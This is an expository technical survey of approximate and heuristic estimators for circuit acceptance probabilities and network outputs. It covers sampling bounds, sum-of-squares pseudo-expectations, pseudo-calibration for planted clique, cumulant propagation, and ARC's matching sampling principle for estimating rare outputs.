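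The estimate is always between 0 and 1 because it is a fraction of the samples. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), which is at most 1/(2√N). For 10,000 samples this is at most 0.005, however many input bits the circuit has. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the error exceeds ε by 2e^(−2Nε²), so 10,000 samples give an estimate within 0.02 of the truth more than 99.9% of the time.

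Linearity and respect for proofs then hold approximately. If the estimates for C, C[x₁ = 0] and C[x₁ = 1] are each within ε of the truth, the estimate for C differs from the average of the other two by at most 2ε. If someone has proved that a₁p(C₁) + … + aₖp(Cₖ) ≤ b, the estimates satisfy the same inequality with b + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₖ|) in place of b. The estimator doesn't use the proof; the bound holds because the proved inequality is true and the estimates are close to the truth.

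If the estimator draws a separate sample for each circuit, this guarantee covers only a limited number of circuits at once. Reusing one list of random inputs extends it to every circuit of a given size. For all circuits with descriptions of up to 10,000 bits, about 35 million samples keep every estimate within 0.01 of the truth, except with a probability of about one in a million. Reusing the list also makes some relations exact. If D accepts every input that C accepts, the estimate for C cannot exceed the estimate for D, and the estimates for a circuit and its negation add up to 1. Relations that depend on the inputs being uniformly distributed still hold only approximately, such as the rule that p(C) is the average of p(C[x₁ = 0]) and p(C[x₁ = 1]).

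This is consistent with Neyman's theorem, which turns exact estimates into exact counts. Recovering the exact count for a formula with 100 variables by sampling would require an error below 2⁻¹⁰¹. That takes about 2²⁰⁰ samples, far more than the 2¹⁰⁰ runs needed to check every input. An error of 1/n or 1/n² requires only polynomially many samples, so the hardness of exact counting does not carry over to estimates with inverse-polynomial error.

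Sampling is almost useless for rare events. If a circuit accepts one input in a billion, 10,000 samples will miss all the accepted inputs with probability 99.999%, and the estimate will be 0, the same as for a circuit that accepts nothing. If one sample is accepted, the estimate is 0.0001, which is 100,000 times too high. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the true value would take about 100 billion samples. An additive error of 0.01 is small for a probability near ½, but too large to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a billion.

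Sampling also does not use arguments. It quickly returns about ½ for the circuit that compares the two halves of a SHA-256 output, but it does so by running thousands of computations that nobody supplied, rather than by treating the output bits as independent.

### A formal theory of approximate counting

Logicians have also built approximate acceptance probabilities into a formal proof system. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* starts from PV₁, a theory for reasoning about polynomial-time algorithms, and adds a function symbol P. The term P_δ(C) stands for an estimate of C's acceptance probability with an error of at most δ. Here δ is 1 divided by the length of an input string, so an exponentially small δ would require an exponentially long input.

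Four axioms govern P. In the last two, β is an extra allowance for rounding, which can be as small as any inverse polynomial.

- The basic axiom says that P_δ(C) is a rational number between 0 and 1, and limits the length of its description.
- The boundary axiom says that if C does not read its inputs, P_δ(C) equals C's constant output exactly.
- Precision consistency says that estimates with different tolerances agree: |P_δ₁(C) − P_δ₂(C)| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + β.
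- Local consistency says that P_δ(C) differs from the average of the estimates for C with its last input bit fixed at 0 and at 1 by at most 2δ + β.

Local consistency is the circuit form of linearity with an error term, and 2δ is the same gap that arises for sampling. Although the axioms do not refer to the true acceptance probability, over the ordinary natural numbers they hold only if every P_δ(C) is within δ of the true acceptance probability of C (Theorem 2.5).

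The proof fixes a circuit's input bits one at a time, tracking the estimate's error until only a single input remains. Suppose that a circuit has 100 input bits and that the error of P_δ(C) exceeds δ by more than 0.01. By precision consistency, an estimate with a tolerance of 1/101,000 must still be wrong by almost 0.01. By local consistency, fixing the last bit at whichever value leaves the larger error reduces that error by at most 3/101,000. Repeating this step for all 100 bits leaves an error of about 0.007. But the circuit then has no inputs left to read, so its estimate must be exact by the boundary axiom, which is a contradiction.

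Sampling is enough to satisfy the axioms when the tolerances δ and β are positive, but if both were 0, the same argument would show that the axioms require exact counting.

The same search through the bits proves two lemmas about coherence. The monotonicity lemma says that if C₁(x) ≤ C₂(x) for every input x, then

P_δ(C₁) ≤ P_δ(C₂) + 2δ + β.

If the inequality failed, the search would find an input that C₁ accepts and C₂ rejects. The global consistency lemma applies this argument in both directions to show that |P_δ(C₁) − P_δ(C₂)| ≤ 2δ + β whenever C₁ and C₂ give the same output on every input. The error does not grow with the number of input bits, because the proof runs the search at a finer tolerance and returns to δ at the end. G_lin, by contrast, needs a proof before it treats equivalent circuits alike.

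Errors accumulate when a calculation combines many estimates. The theory proves the union bound (the probability that at least one of m events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities) up to an error of (2δ + β)m. For 1,000 events and δ = 0.001, the error is at least 2, so the bound gives no information. The bound is useful only if the tolerance is well below 1/m.

The theory also proves that the expectation of a product of two quantities is close to the product of their expectations, but only when the quantities use separate random bits. It has no presumption of independence for quantities whose relation is unknown.

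Additive error also rules out some familiar proofs. The theory can estimate the size of a set of n-bit strings only to within a polynomial fraction of 2ⁿ. The usual proofs of Ramsey's theorem, that every large enough network contains some order, count sets much smaller than that and need an error proportional to the size of the set. The theory also restricts nested estimates, because P does not accept circuits that call P. It therefore cannot in general directly express the probability that some other estimated probability is large, whereas iterated estimation requires an estimator to handle expressions about its own estimates.

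Sampling satisfies the four axioms with high probability, but it uses random bits. It is an open problem whether some deterministic polynomial-time function satisfies them and PV₁ can prove that it does. A positive answer would settle a central question about randomness by showing that prBPP = prP. Roughly, this equality means that deterministic polynomial-time algorithms can solve every yes-or-no problem that randomised ones can. Researchers have proved it from a plausible but unproved assumption about circuit size.

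### Respecting only low-degree proofs

The sum-of-squares method keeps linearity exact but limits which proofs the estimates must respect. It deals with polynomials in variables x₁, …, xₙ. Writing a polynomial as a sum of squares of other polynomials proves that it is never negative. The degree of the proof is the highest degree of any of the squares.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington define a degree-d pseudo-expectation as a function Ẽ that assigns a number to every polynomial of degree at most d and meets three conditions:

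- It is linear, so Ẽ[ap + bq] = aẼ[p] + bẼ[q].
- It is normalised, so Ẽ[1] = 1.
- Ẽ[h²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial h of degree at most d/2.

Constraints on the variables add equations that Ẽ must satisfy. For example, if each variable is +1 or −1, replacing xᵢ² with 1 anywhere in an expression must not change its value under Ẽ.

Every probability distribution gives a pseudo-expectation, but some pseudo-expectations do not come from any distribution. Even these respect every sum-of-squares proof of degree at most d, including proofs that nobody has supplied. The earlier form of respect for proofs is weaker in this one way, because it applies only when the estimator receives the corresponding argument.

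To find a pseudo-expectation, an algorithm arranges the values of Ẽ in a matrix with a row and a column for each product of at most d/2 variables. The condition on squares is equivalent to this matrix being positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. Standard methods of semidefinite programming, which extends linear programming to such matrices, then take time n^O(d), which is polynomial for any fixed d. With 100 two-valued variables and d = 4, the matrix has 5,051 rows and about 4.1 million distinct unknowns, compared with the 2¹⁰⁰ probabilities of a full distribution.

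This running time assumes that the numbers stay reasonably short. Raghavendra and Weitz (2017), in *On the Bit Complexity of Sum-of-Squares Proofs*, credit Ryan O'Donnell with noticing that a low-degree proof may need coefficients with exponentially many digits, which would make the ellipsoid method take exponential time. They give a condition that rules this out in many common uses, such as looking for large cliques in a graph. They also construct a system of two-valued variables that has a degree-2 proof, but where any proof with small coefficients must have degree at least proportional to √n.

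*Monomial-size vs. Bit-complexity in Sums-of-Squares and Polynomial Calculus* (2021) gives constraints that can be refuted with polynomially many terms, but every refutation needs exponentially many bits. The constraints do not come from a logical formula in the usual form, an AND of ORs. *On the Degree Automatability of Sum-of-Squares Proofs* (2025) shows that, for the systems it covers, a preprocessing step that earlier work used to keep the numbers short is unnecessary.

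A computer finds Ẽ only to limited precision, and a tiny violation of one condition can become large when a proof multiplies it by an enormous coefficient. In practice, the estimates therefore respect low-degree proofs with moderate coefficients.

### Three variables that disagree too often

Suppose that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each +1 or −1, with average 0, and that each pair has correlation −½. At degree 2 this is allowed. For any h = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃, linearity gives

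Ẽ[h²] = c₀² + ½(c₁ − c₂)² + ½(c₁ − c₃)² + ½(c₂ − c₃)²,

which is never negative.

No real distribution has these correlations. Among three values of ±1, at least two are equal, so x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is 3 if all three agree and −1 otherwise. Its average must therefore be at least −1, but the three correlations add up to −3/2. One set of "probabilities" that reproduces the correlations gives −1/16 to each of the two assignments in which all the variables agree, and 3/16 to each of the other six. These add up to 1, and every degree-2 square has a nonnegative average under them even though two of them are negative.

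The problem does appear at degree 4. Let f = 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which equals 4 when all the variables agree and 0 otherwise. Then f² = 4f, so a degree-4 pseudo-expectation must satisfy Ẽ[f] = Ẽ[f²]/4 ≥ 0, but the proposed correlations give Ẽ[f] = −½. This proof is not available at degree 2 because f² has degree 4.

A similar limit explains how pseudo-expectations avoid Neyman's theorem. The following construction is derived from the definitions. Each input and gate of a circuit gets a variable that is 0 or 1, and each gate is written as an equation, such as g = ab for an AND gate. The pseudo-expectation Ẽ must give the correct average for every product of up to d input bits, and these averages are easy to compute. If g is the output gate, Ẽ[g] estimates the circuit's acceptance probability, and 2Ẽ[x₁g] and 2Ẽ[(1 − x₁)g] estimate that probability with x₁ fixed at 1 and at 0.

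These estimates satisfy linearity exactly, because x₁g and (1 − x₁)g add up to g. They also stay between 0 and 1 as long as at most d/2 − 1 input bits are fixed, which is four bits when d = 10. Neyman's proof relies on the bounds holding after every input bit has been fixed, which would require a degree more than twice the number of inputs and hence exponential time. The efficient estimator therefore has no guaranteed bounds, and eventually no estimates at all, for circuits with many fixed bits.

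### Beliefs of a bounded observer

The computer scientist Boaz Barak interprets pseudo-expectations as the beliefs of someone with limited computing power. His blog post *A different type of pseudo* (2015) considers a logical formula with exactly one satisfying assignment. The formula determines every variable, but someone who cannot find the assignment might still want to say that x₇ is 1 with probability 60%.

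An ordinary distribution cannot express this belief, because even a weak reasoner can see that every clause of the formula must hold, and only one assignment satisfies them all. Barak therefore allows negative probabilities for complete assignments and requires only that Ẽ[T] ≥ 0 whenever the bounded observer can prove that T ≥ 0. The belief about x₇ can then be 60%. The observer can even hold coherent beliefs about the satisfying assignments of a formula that has none, as long as it cannot prove that there are none.

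The aim is close to that of heuristic estimators. Barak wondered whether such objects could formalise how number theorists treat the primes as random, and asked in the abstract of a 2016 talk, *Computational Bayesianism, Sums of Squares, and Unicorns*, what "the probability that 2^81712357 − 1 is prime" could mean.

However, low-degree proofs only roughly model what an efficient reasoner can work out. Consider a large random system of equations, each specifying whether the sum of three unknown bits is odd or even. If there are enough equations, no assignment satisfies much more than half of them, but Dima Grigoriev constructed a pseudo-expectation under which all of them hold. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, would show in polynomial time that the system has no solution, a contradiction that low-degree sum-of-squares proofs can't detect.

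### Pseudo-calibration and the planted clique

Many pseudo-expectations usually satisfy the required conditions, just as linearity and respect for proofs leave many choices for G_lin. *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016) introduced pseudo-calibration, a principle for selecting one of these pseudo-expectations.

A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to each other. In a random network of n points, where each possible link is present with probability ½, the largest clique usually has about 2 log₂ n points, or about 40 when n is a million. In the planted clique problem, someone secretly chooses about ω points and adds all the missing links between them. The task is to find the chosen points. The known polynomial-time algorithms work only when ω is at least some fixed fraction of √n, where √n is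 1,000 if n is a million.

Let xᵢ be 1 if point i is in the planted clique and 0 otherwise. The network G almost always determines x, but an observer who cannot find the clique might give each point a probability of ω/n. This guess is right on average. Pseudo-calibration extends that requirement to every function f(G, x) that is a low-degree polynomial in both the links and the variables xᵢ:

average of Ẽ_G[f] over random networks = average of f(G, x) over networks with a planted clique.

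The left side uses networks without a planted clique, on the assumption that the observer cannot tell them from networks with one. As *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* (2020) notes, any polynomial equation that always holds for planted cliques then also holds for the estimates. For example, two unlinked points cannot both be in a clique, so the estimated probability that both are in the planted clique is 0.

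If Ẽ_G itself must be a low-degree polynomial in the links, the condition determines it. Write G_ij = 1 if points i and j are linked and −1 if they are not. For a single point, the estimate begins

Ẽ_G[xᵢ] = ω/n + (ω/n)² · (sum of G_ij over all other points j) + …

*Nonlinear Random Matrices and Applications to the Sum of Squares Hierarchy* (2023) gives the general coefficient as ω/n raised to the power of the number of points involved. If all those points are in the clique, every link among them is present. Otherwise, at least one link is still random, and its values of +1 and −1 average to zero.

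With n = 10,000 and ω = 50, the starting estimate is 0.005. The second term adds 0.0025 for a point with 100 more neighbours than non-neighbours, which is about one standard deviation above average. The estimate is higher for well-connected points because they are more likely to be in the clique.

An earlier construction by Feige and Krauthgamer lacked such corrections. It gave every point the same probability and gave 0 to any set that was not a clique. Barak and colleagues show that it fails for the polynomial p, defined as the square of the sum of G_ij·xⱼ over j, for a fixed point i. When i is in the planted clique, the sum is about ω, so the average of p² over planted networks is at least (ω/n) · ω⁴. The Feige–Krauthgamer estimate of p² averages only about ω², up to a constant factor. For n = 1,000,000 and ω = 500, these figures are about 31 million and 250,000. The square of a related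 polynomial then has a negative estimate, which is impossible for a pseudo-expectation.

Most of the 2016 paper is a proof that the calibrated estimates pass this test. For almost every random network, a valid degree-d pseudo-expectation describes a clique of size n^(½ − c√(d/log n)), where c is a constant. For any fixed d, the exponent approaches ½ as the network grows. The observer can therefore have coherent, calibrated beliefs about a clique of several hundred points in a network whose largest clique has about 40, and no low-degree proof will contradict them.

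Like accuracy, pseudo-calibration depends on a background distribution, here the one that plants the clique. Barak and colleagues defend this distribution as a natural prior because it is the maximum-entropy distribution over cliques of the given size. No distribution is as obvious a choice for a single circuit or matrix that comes from no particular random process.

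## Estimators that put efficiency first: cumulant propagation and the comparison with sampling

Sum-of-squares methods start from conditions on the estimates and then look for numbers that meet them. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues instead started with a fast calculation, called cumulant propagation, and then checked which of their six properties it had. ARC has since returned to this method, but now judges it by whether it is as accurate as random sampling using the same amount of computation.

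### Means and covariances

Cumulant propagation estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which combines real numbers by addition and multiplication. The inputs z₁, …, zₙ are independent standard normal variables.

The crudest version, mean propagation, estimates the mean of each gate. Constants keep their value and inputs have mean 0. At an addition gate, it adds the means, which introduces no new error. At a multiplication gate, it applies the presumption of independence and multiplies the means, which is correct only if the two factors are uncorrelated. For example, it estimates the mean of z₁² as 0 × 0 = 0, although the true mean is 1.

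Covariance propagation also records the variance of every gate and the covariance of every pair of gates. The rule for the mean of a product then becomes

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

The paper's example is the product of X = z₁ + z₂ and Y = 1 + z₂. Their means are 0 and 1, so mean propagation estimates the mean of the product as 0. But both factors contain z₂, so their covariance is 1, and adding it gives 0 × 1 + 1 = 1. This is correct, because XY = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂², and only z₂² has a nonzero mean.

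If a later gate uses XY, the algorithm also needs the covariance of XY with other gates. The exact formula is

Cov(XY, Z) = E[X]·Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]·Cov(X, Z) + κ(X, Y, Z),

where κ(X, Y, Z) measures a three-way interaction that the covariances do not determine. Covariance propagation sets this term to 0, its value when X, Y and Z are jointly normal. Christiano and colleagues justify the choice by noting that the normal distribution has the most entropy for given covariances, and that it is unclear in which direction the truth would depart from it.

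### Higher cumulants

The term κ(X, Y, Z) is a joint cumulant. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. Larger cumulants follow from a general rule: to get the mean of a product, divide the variables into groups in every possible way, multiply the cumulants of the groups, and add up the results. For three variables this gives

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + Cov(X, Y)·E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)·E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)·E[X] + E[X]·E[Y]·E[Z].

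A joint cumulant is 0 whenever the variables split into two groups that are independent of each other. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose broadening the presumption of independence by assuming that any joint cumulant is 0 until someone points out an interaction.

Two exact rules carry cumulants through a circuit. Let R be any list of other gates. At an addition gate,

κ(X + Y, R) = κ(X, R) + κ(Y, R).

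At a multiplication gate,

κ(XY, R) = κ(X, Y, R) + the sum of κ(X, S)·κ(Y, T) over all ways of dividing R into S and T,

where S or T may be empty. All the error comes from cumulants that the algorithm does not track, which it replaces with 0 wherever they appear. A heuristic argument is a list of cumulants to track. Given several arguments, the algorithm combines their lists, and its running time grows roughly as the square of the number of cumulants on the combined list.

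To see the effect of the dropped terms, let W = (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), and let the circuit also compute W² and then W³. The figures in the table follow from the rules but are not in the paper.

| What the algorithm tracks | Estimated mean of W | Estimated mean of W³ |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 0 | 0 |
| Means, variances and covariances | 1 | 16 |
| All cumulants of up to three variables | 1 | 28 |
| All cumulants of up to four variables | 1 | 42 |
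| True value | 1 | 42 |

Covariance propagation correctly computes that W has mean 1 and variance 5 and that W² has mean 6. Its estimate for the mean of W³ is too low by 26, which is the third cumulant of W.

Christiano and colleagues say that tracking more cumulants improved their estimates in practice, but they report no experiments. They also found it hard to formally state what makes the method good. One can easily build circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than having no estimate, and a result about random circuits would apply only to the chosen distribution of circuits.

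### Squares with negative averages

According to the paper, cumulant propagation has all six properties except respect for proofs. It lacks this property because it can estimate the average of a square as negative, even though it is trivial to prove that squares are non-negative.

This already happens with covariances. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, guessing 0 for the unknown covariance led to an estimate of −1.2 for the average of a square. Cumulant propagation makes the same guess for any covariance it doesn't track. Tracking every covariance prevents such impossible estimates and takes only polynomial time. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues know of no remedy that avoids exponential time.

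Their example is a variable X with mean 0, variance 1, fourth cumulant 100, and third and fifth cumulants 0. The average of X⁴ is then 100 + 3 = 103. If the algorithm does not track the sixth cumulant, it takes the average of X⁶ to be 15 × 100 + 15 = 1,515, and so

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200 × 103 + 1,515 = −9,085.

(The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 for the average of X⁴.) The default of 0 is far too low here. The average of X⁶ must be at least 103², so any real variable with these lower cumulants has a sixth cumulant of at least 9,094.

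One repair is to replace a negative estimate with 0 when the estimator is given a proof that the quantity is a sum of squares. Christiano and colleagues find this highly unsatisfying because it discards all the information behind the estimate, picks the lowest possible value, and, in its simple form, breaks linearity. It also implies an odd belief about the uncomputed terms. For example, the permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of squares, but the terms computed so far can add up to a negative number. Changing the estimate to 0 then amounts to assuming that the remaining terms exactly cancel the computed ones.

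Another option is to ignore the troublesome covariances. But if A, B, C and D have mean 0 and Cov(A, B) = Cov(C, D) = 1, these covariances are a strong reason to estimate the average of ABCD as 1 instead of 0. Christiano and colleagues fear that an estimator that ignored such reasons would ignore nearly all information.

They could do better only in special cases. Suppose five variables in a row each have variance 1 and covariance 0.9 with their neighbours. Setting the other covariances to 0 gives y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ an impossible variance of −2.2. The maximum-entropy guess for the covariance of variables k places apart is 0.9ᵏ, which gives a variance of about 1. An algorithm can compute the maximum-entropy guess in linear time for this and any other tree-shaped pattern of known covariances. In 2022 their research priority was to find a general estimator that used the information in cumulants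 and still respected proofs, especially sum-of-squares proofs.

### Deduction and induction

Random sampling never estimates a square as negative, and it needs no arguments. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis based mostly on work at ARC, explains why ARC still wants an alternative. Wu calls reasoning deductive if it works from the structure of an expression, and inductive if it generalises from observed cases. Sampling is inductive, so it can show that a circuit usually outputs 1 but can't explain why.

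The two kinds of estimator respond differently to the same data. Suppose that someone runs a circuit with n input bits on 100 inputs and it outputs 1 every time. A sampling estimator returns 1. Wu's deductive estimator corrects its default of ½ only for those 100 inputs and returns

(½ · (2ⁿ − 100) + 100) / 2ⁿ.

For n = 10 this is about 0.55, and for n = 100 it is almost exactly ½. Randomness does not separate them, because a program that picked the 100 inputs with a deterministic pseudorandom generator and averaged the outputs would still be generalising.

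Deductive estimates can be very poor. Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids by treating the 27 constraints (nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks) as independent, which gives 0.00003. Using the exact number of grids with valid blocks, and presuming independence only for the rows and columns, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. The second estimate is still far too low because it ignores correlations between the row and column constraints.

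Wu writes that there is no satisfactory list of desired properties for the universal estimator G, "much less a construction". He treats G as an aspiration and studies estimators for particular kinds of computation. His deduction-projection estimators alternate exact steps with simplifications. One of them is covariance propagation through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The estimator models the values in one layer as jointly normal, computes the means and covariances after the next layer, and replaces the resulting distribution with the normal distribution that has those means and covariances.

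Every layer then has an actual probability distribution, so no weighted sum of its values can have a negative variance. Wu notes that cumulant propagation beyond covariances has no comparable interpretation as a projection onto simpler distributions, which is consistent with the failure with X⁶.

Wu also tested simplified estimators of this type on small language models, using them to estimate the probability of outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to detect. They were more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, which draws more samples where the rare output is likely and corrects for the oversampling.

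### The matching sampling principle

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) made the comparison with sampling a research goal. According to the post, ARC previously had "no particular benchmark" for deciding when its estimates were good enough. ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even though such behavior may be too rare to observe. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million, sampling needs about 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs and multiply them.

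The new benchmark is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about functions M_θ(c, x). Here M is an architecture, such as a type of neural network, θ is its parameters, c is a context, and x is a random input. Both c and x are uniformly random strings of bits. The principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G_M, such that for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, for which the following holds at every tolerance ε > 0:

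- G_M(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
- E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
- G_M is mechanistic.

The time limit is the time it takes to run M_θ on 1/ε² random inputs, and the error limit is the mean squared error of the average of those outputs. For example, if M_θ outputs 0 and 1 equally often in every context and ε = 0.01, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs and have a typical error of up to 0.005.

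ARC's first attempt at the principle had no context, so π could simply contain the answer. With a context c, π has to help with many questions at once, because it cannot depend on c. ARC requires accuracy only on average over c, since a context could encode an arbitrary program about which π contains no information.

"Mechanistic" means roughly what Wu means by deductive, and it has no formal definition. Random sampling meets the other two conditions by construction, so only this condition can exclude it. In 2025 ARC offered the rule of thumb, which it called not entirely correct, that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post by an ARC researcher, allows an estimator to choose at random which cases it examines, as long as it does not assume that the unexamined cases resemble them.

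ARC asks estimators only to match sampling because some functions have too little structure to do much better. Suppose a circuit's output depends on just 10 of its input bits and otherwise follows no pattern. The explanation can identify the 10 bits, and the estimator can then run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it estimates the output as ½ for each of the others. By direct calculation, its mean squared error is then about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random samples. ARC expects a much larger advantage over sampling for trained neural networks, which have more structure.

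The principle also has an average-case form, in which the parameters and the explanation are empty and the context is the entire problem, such as all the weights of a random network. In this form, the principle is that some mechanistic estimator matches sampling on average over random instances. Another version, called "train and explain", addresses the practical problem that an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. One algorithm produces θ by training from a random seed, and a second algorithm must produce π from the same seed in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error is averaged over seeds as well as contexts.

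### Random products and random networks

ARC's first result concerned random half-spaces. Given k random unit vectors in n dimensions, the task is to estimate the probability that another random unit vector has a non-negative dot product with all of them. This probability is the average of a product of k functions, each of which is 1 if the corresponding dot product is non-negative and 0 otherwise.

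ARC's algorithm multiplies in one function at a time. After each step it replaces the result with the polynomial of degree at most d that has the smallest average squared error, and at the end it computes the average of the last polynomial exactly. The degree d is the largest for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². With n = 100 dimensions and 1/ε² = 10,000 samples, d is 2 and each polynomial has 5,151 coefficients. Finding each polynomial by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. ARC instead writes the polynomials in the Hermite basis, which reduces the total time to O(k(log 1/ε)²/ε²), compared with O(kn/ε²) for sampling. ARC says the algorithm competes with sampling in theory and in practice, measured by squared error averaged over the random vectors.

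The method extends to other averages of products if the random factors have a suitable symmetry. ARC used it to estimate the acceptance probability of formulas with randomly chosen literals, where each clause is a factor, and the permanent of an n × n matrix whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The permanent fits because it equals n! times the average, over random permutations, of a product with one entry from each row. A later post describes these as "relatively general methods" for what ARC calls expectations of random products.

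For random MLPs, ARC went back to cumulant propagation. The network has a fixed number of hidden layers, each as wide as the input, and a single output. Its weights are independent normal variables, scaled so that activations have the same variance throughout, and its inputs are standard normal. The algorithm replaces ReLU with a polynomial approximation and passes cumulants of up to d different activations from layer to layer, where d is the largest integer with nᵈ < 1/ε². For a network of width 1,000 and a budget of ten million samples, it tracks means, covariances, and some higher cumulants in which the same activation appears more than once. It tracks cumulants of three different activations only when the budget exceeds a billion samples.

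The standard is again squared error, averaged over the random weights, in the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. In 2025 ARC reported an experiment in which the algorithm competed with sampling, and a proof sketch for very wide networks of constant depth. The post gives no measured errors and says the results are not yet ready for publication. The later post calls the algorithm one of the "crown jewels" of the approach and says it is more efficient than sampling. ARC has launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve on its algorithms for random MLPs.

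Cumulant propagation is harder for trained networks. ARC studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random but the second can take any values, including trained ones. In these networks, high-order cumulants may be the largest, so dropping them is no longer safe. ARC's partial solution uses the explanation π to describe the network as a polynomial, but in 2025 ARC still lacked an efficient way to compute the output's cumulants from that description. In a later post, the researcher writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

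### Coherence under the new standard

*Competing with sampling* does not mention linearity or respect for proofs, so the arguments below use the definition of the matching sampling principle to derive what it implies about these properties. The paper does not reject the properties either, and the later post describes the principle as a descendant of heuristic estimation.

Accurate estimates, including those from sampling, are approximately linear, but exact linearity conflicts with matching sampling. Suppose one polynomial-time estimator, without explanations, matches sampling on random formulas, however many variables the context already fixes. When all the variables are fixed, the output no longer varies, so the error limit is 0 and the estimator must return the correct output for every formula and assignment. If it also satisfied the circuit form of linearity, it would count satisfying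 assignments exactly, which is impossible in polynomial time unless P = PP. The principle itself avoids this conflict because it allows a separate estimator for each architecture and does not require their estimates to be consistent with each other.

The principle does not require linearity, so it also removes one objection to replacing negative estimates of a probability with 0. An estimator that matches sampling will still match it after this change.

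The role of arguments has changed even more. Respect for proofs protects an estimate against any further arguments, but the principle involves only one explanation, chosen to be helpful. The estimator does not have to merge it with others or check that it is true. ARC defends unverified explanations with the example of a training process that tries many random parameters and keeps an unusually unlucky set. An algorithm that tracked the search can report that the parameters are unlucky, but it has no short way to prove it. ARC estimates that requiring verifiable explanations would mean giving the estimator more time by a factor of the length of θ, and doubts that this would be feasible in practice. The estimators for the solved problems, including random half-spaces and random MLPs, use no explanation, so these problems do not test how an estimator should respond to arguments.

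The principle also relies on a background distribution, which was an objection to accuracy in 2024. The error limit is an average over contexts, so an estimator can meet it and still contradict a proof about a particular context.

One special case is closer to the original idea of a single estimator for all expressions. If M is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, and stops after a million steps, the principle requires one mechanistic estimator that works for every such program when given a suitable explanation. ARC notes that this estimator would also solve the problem for every other architecture. As a possible route to it, ARC suggests random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step and can in principle carry out any computation. ARC expects these to be much harder than random MLPs.
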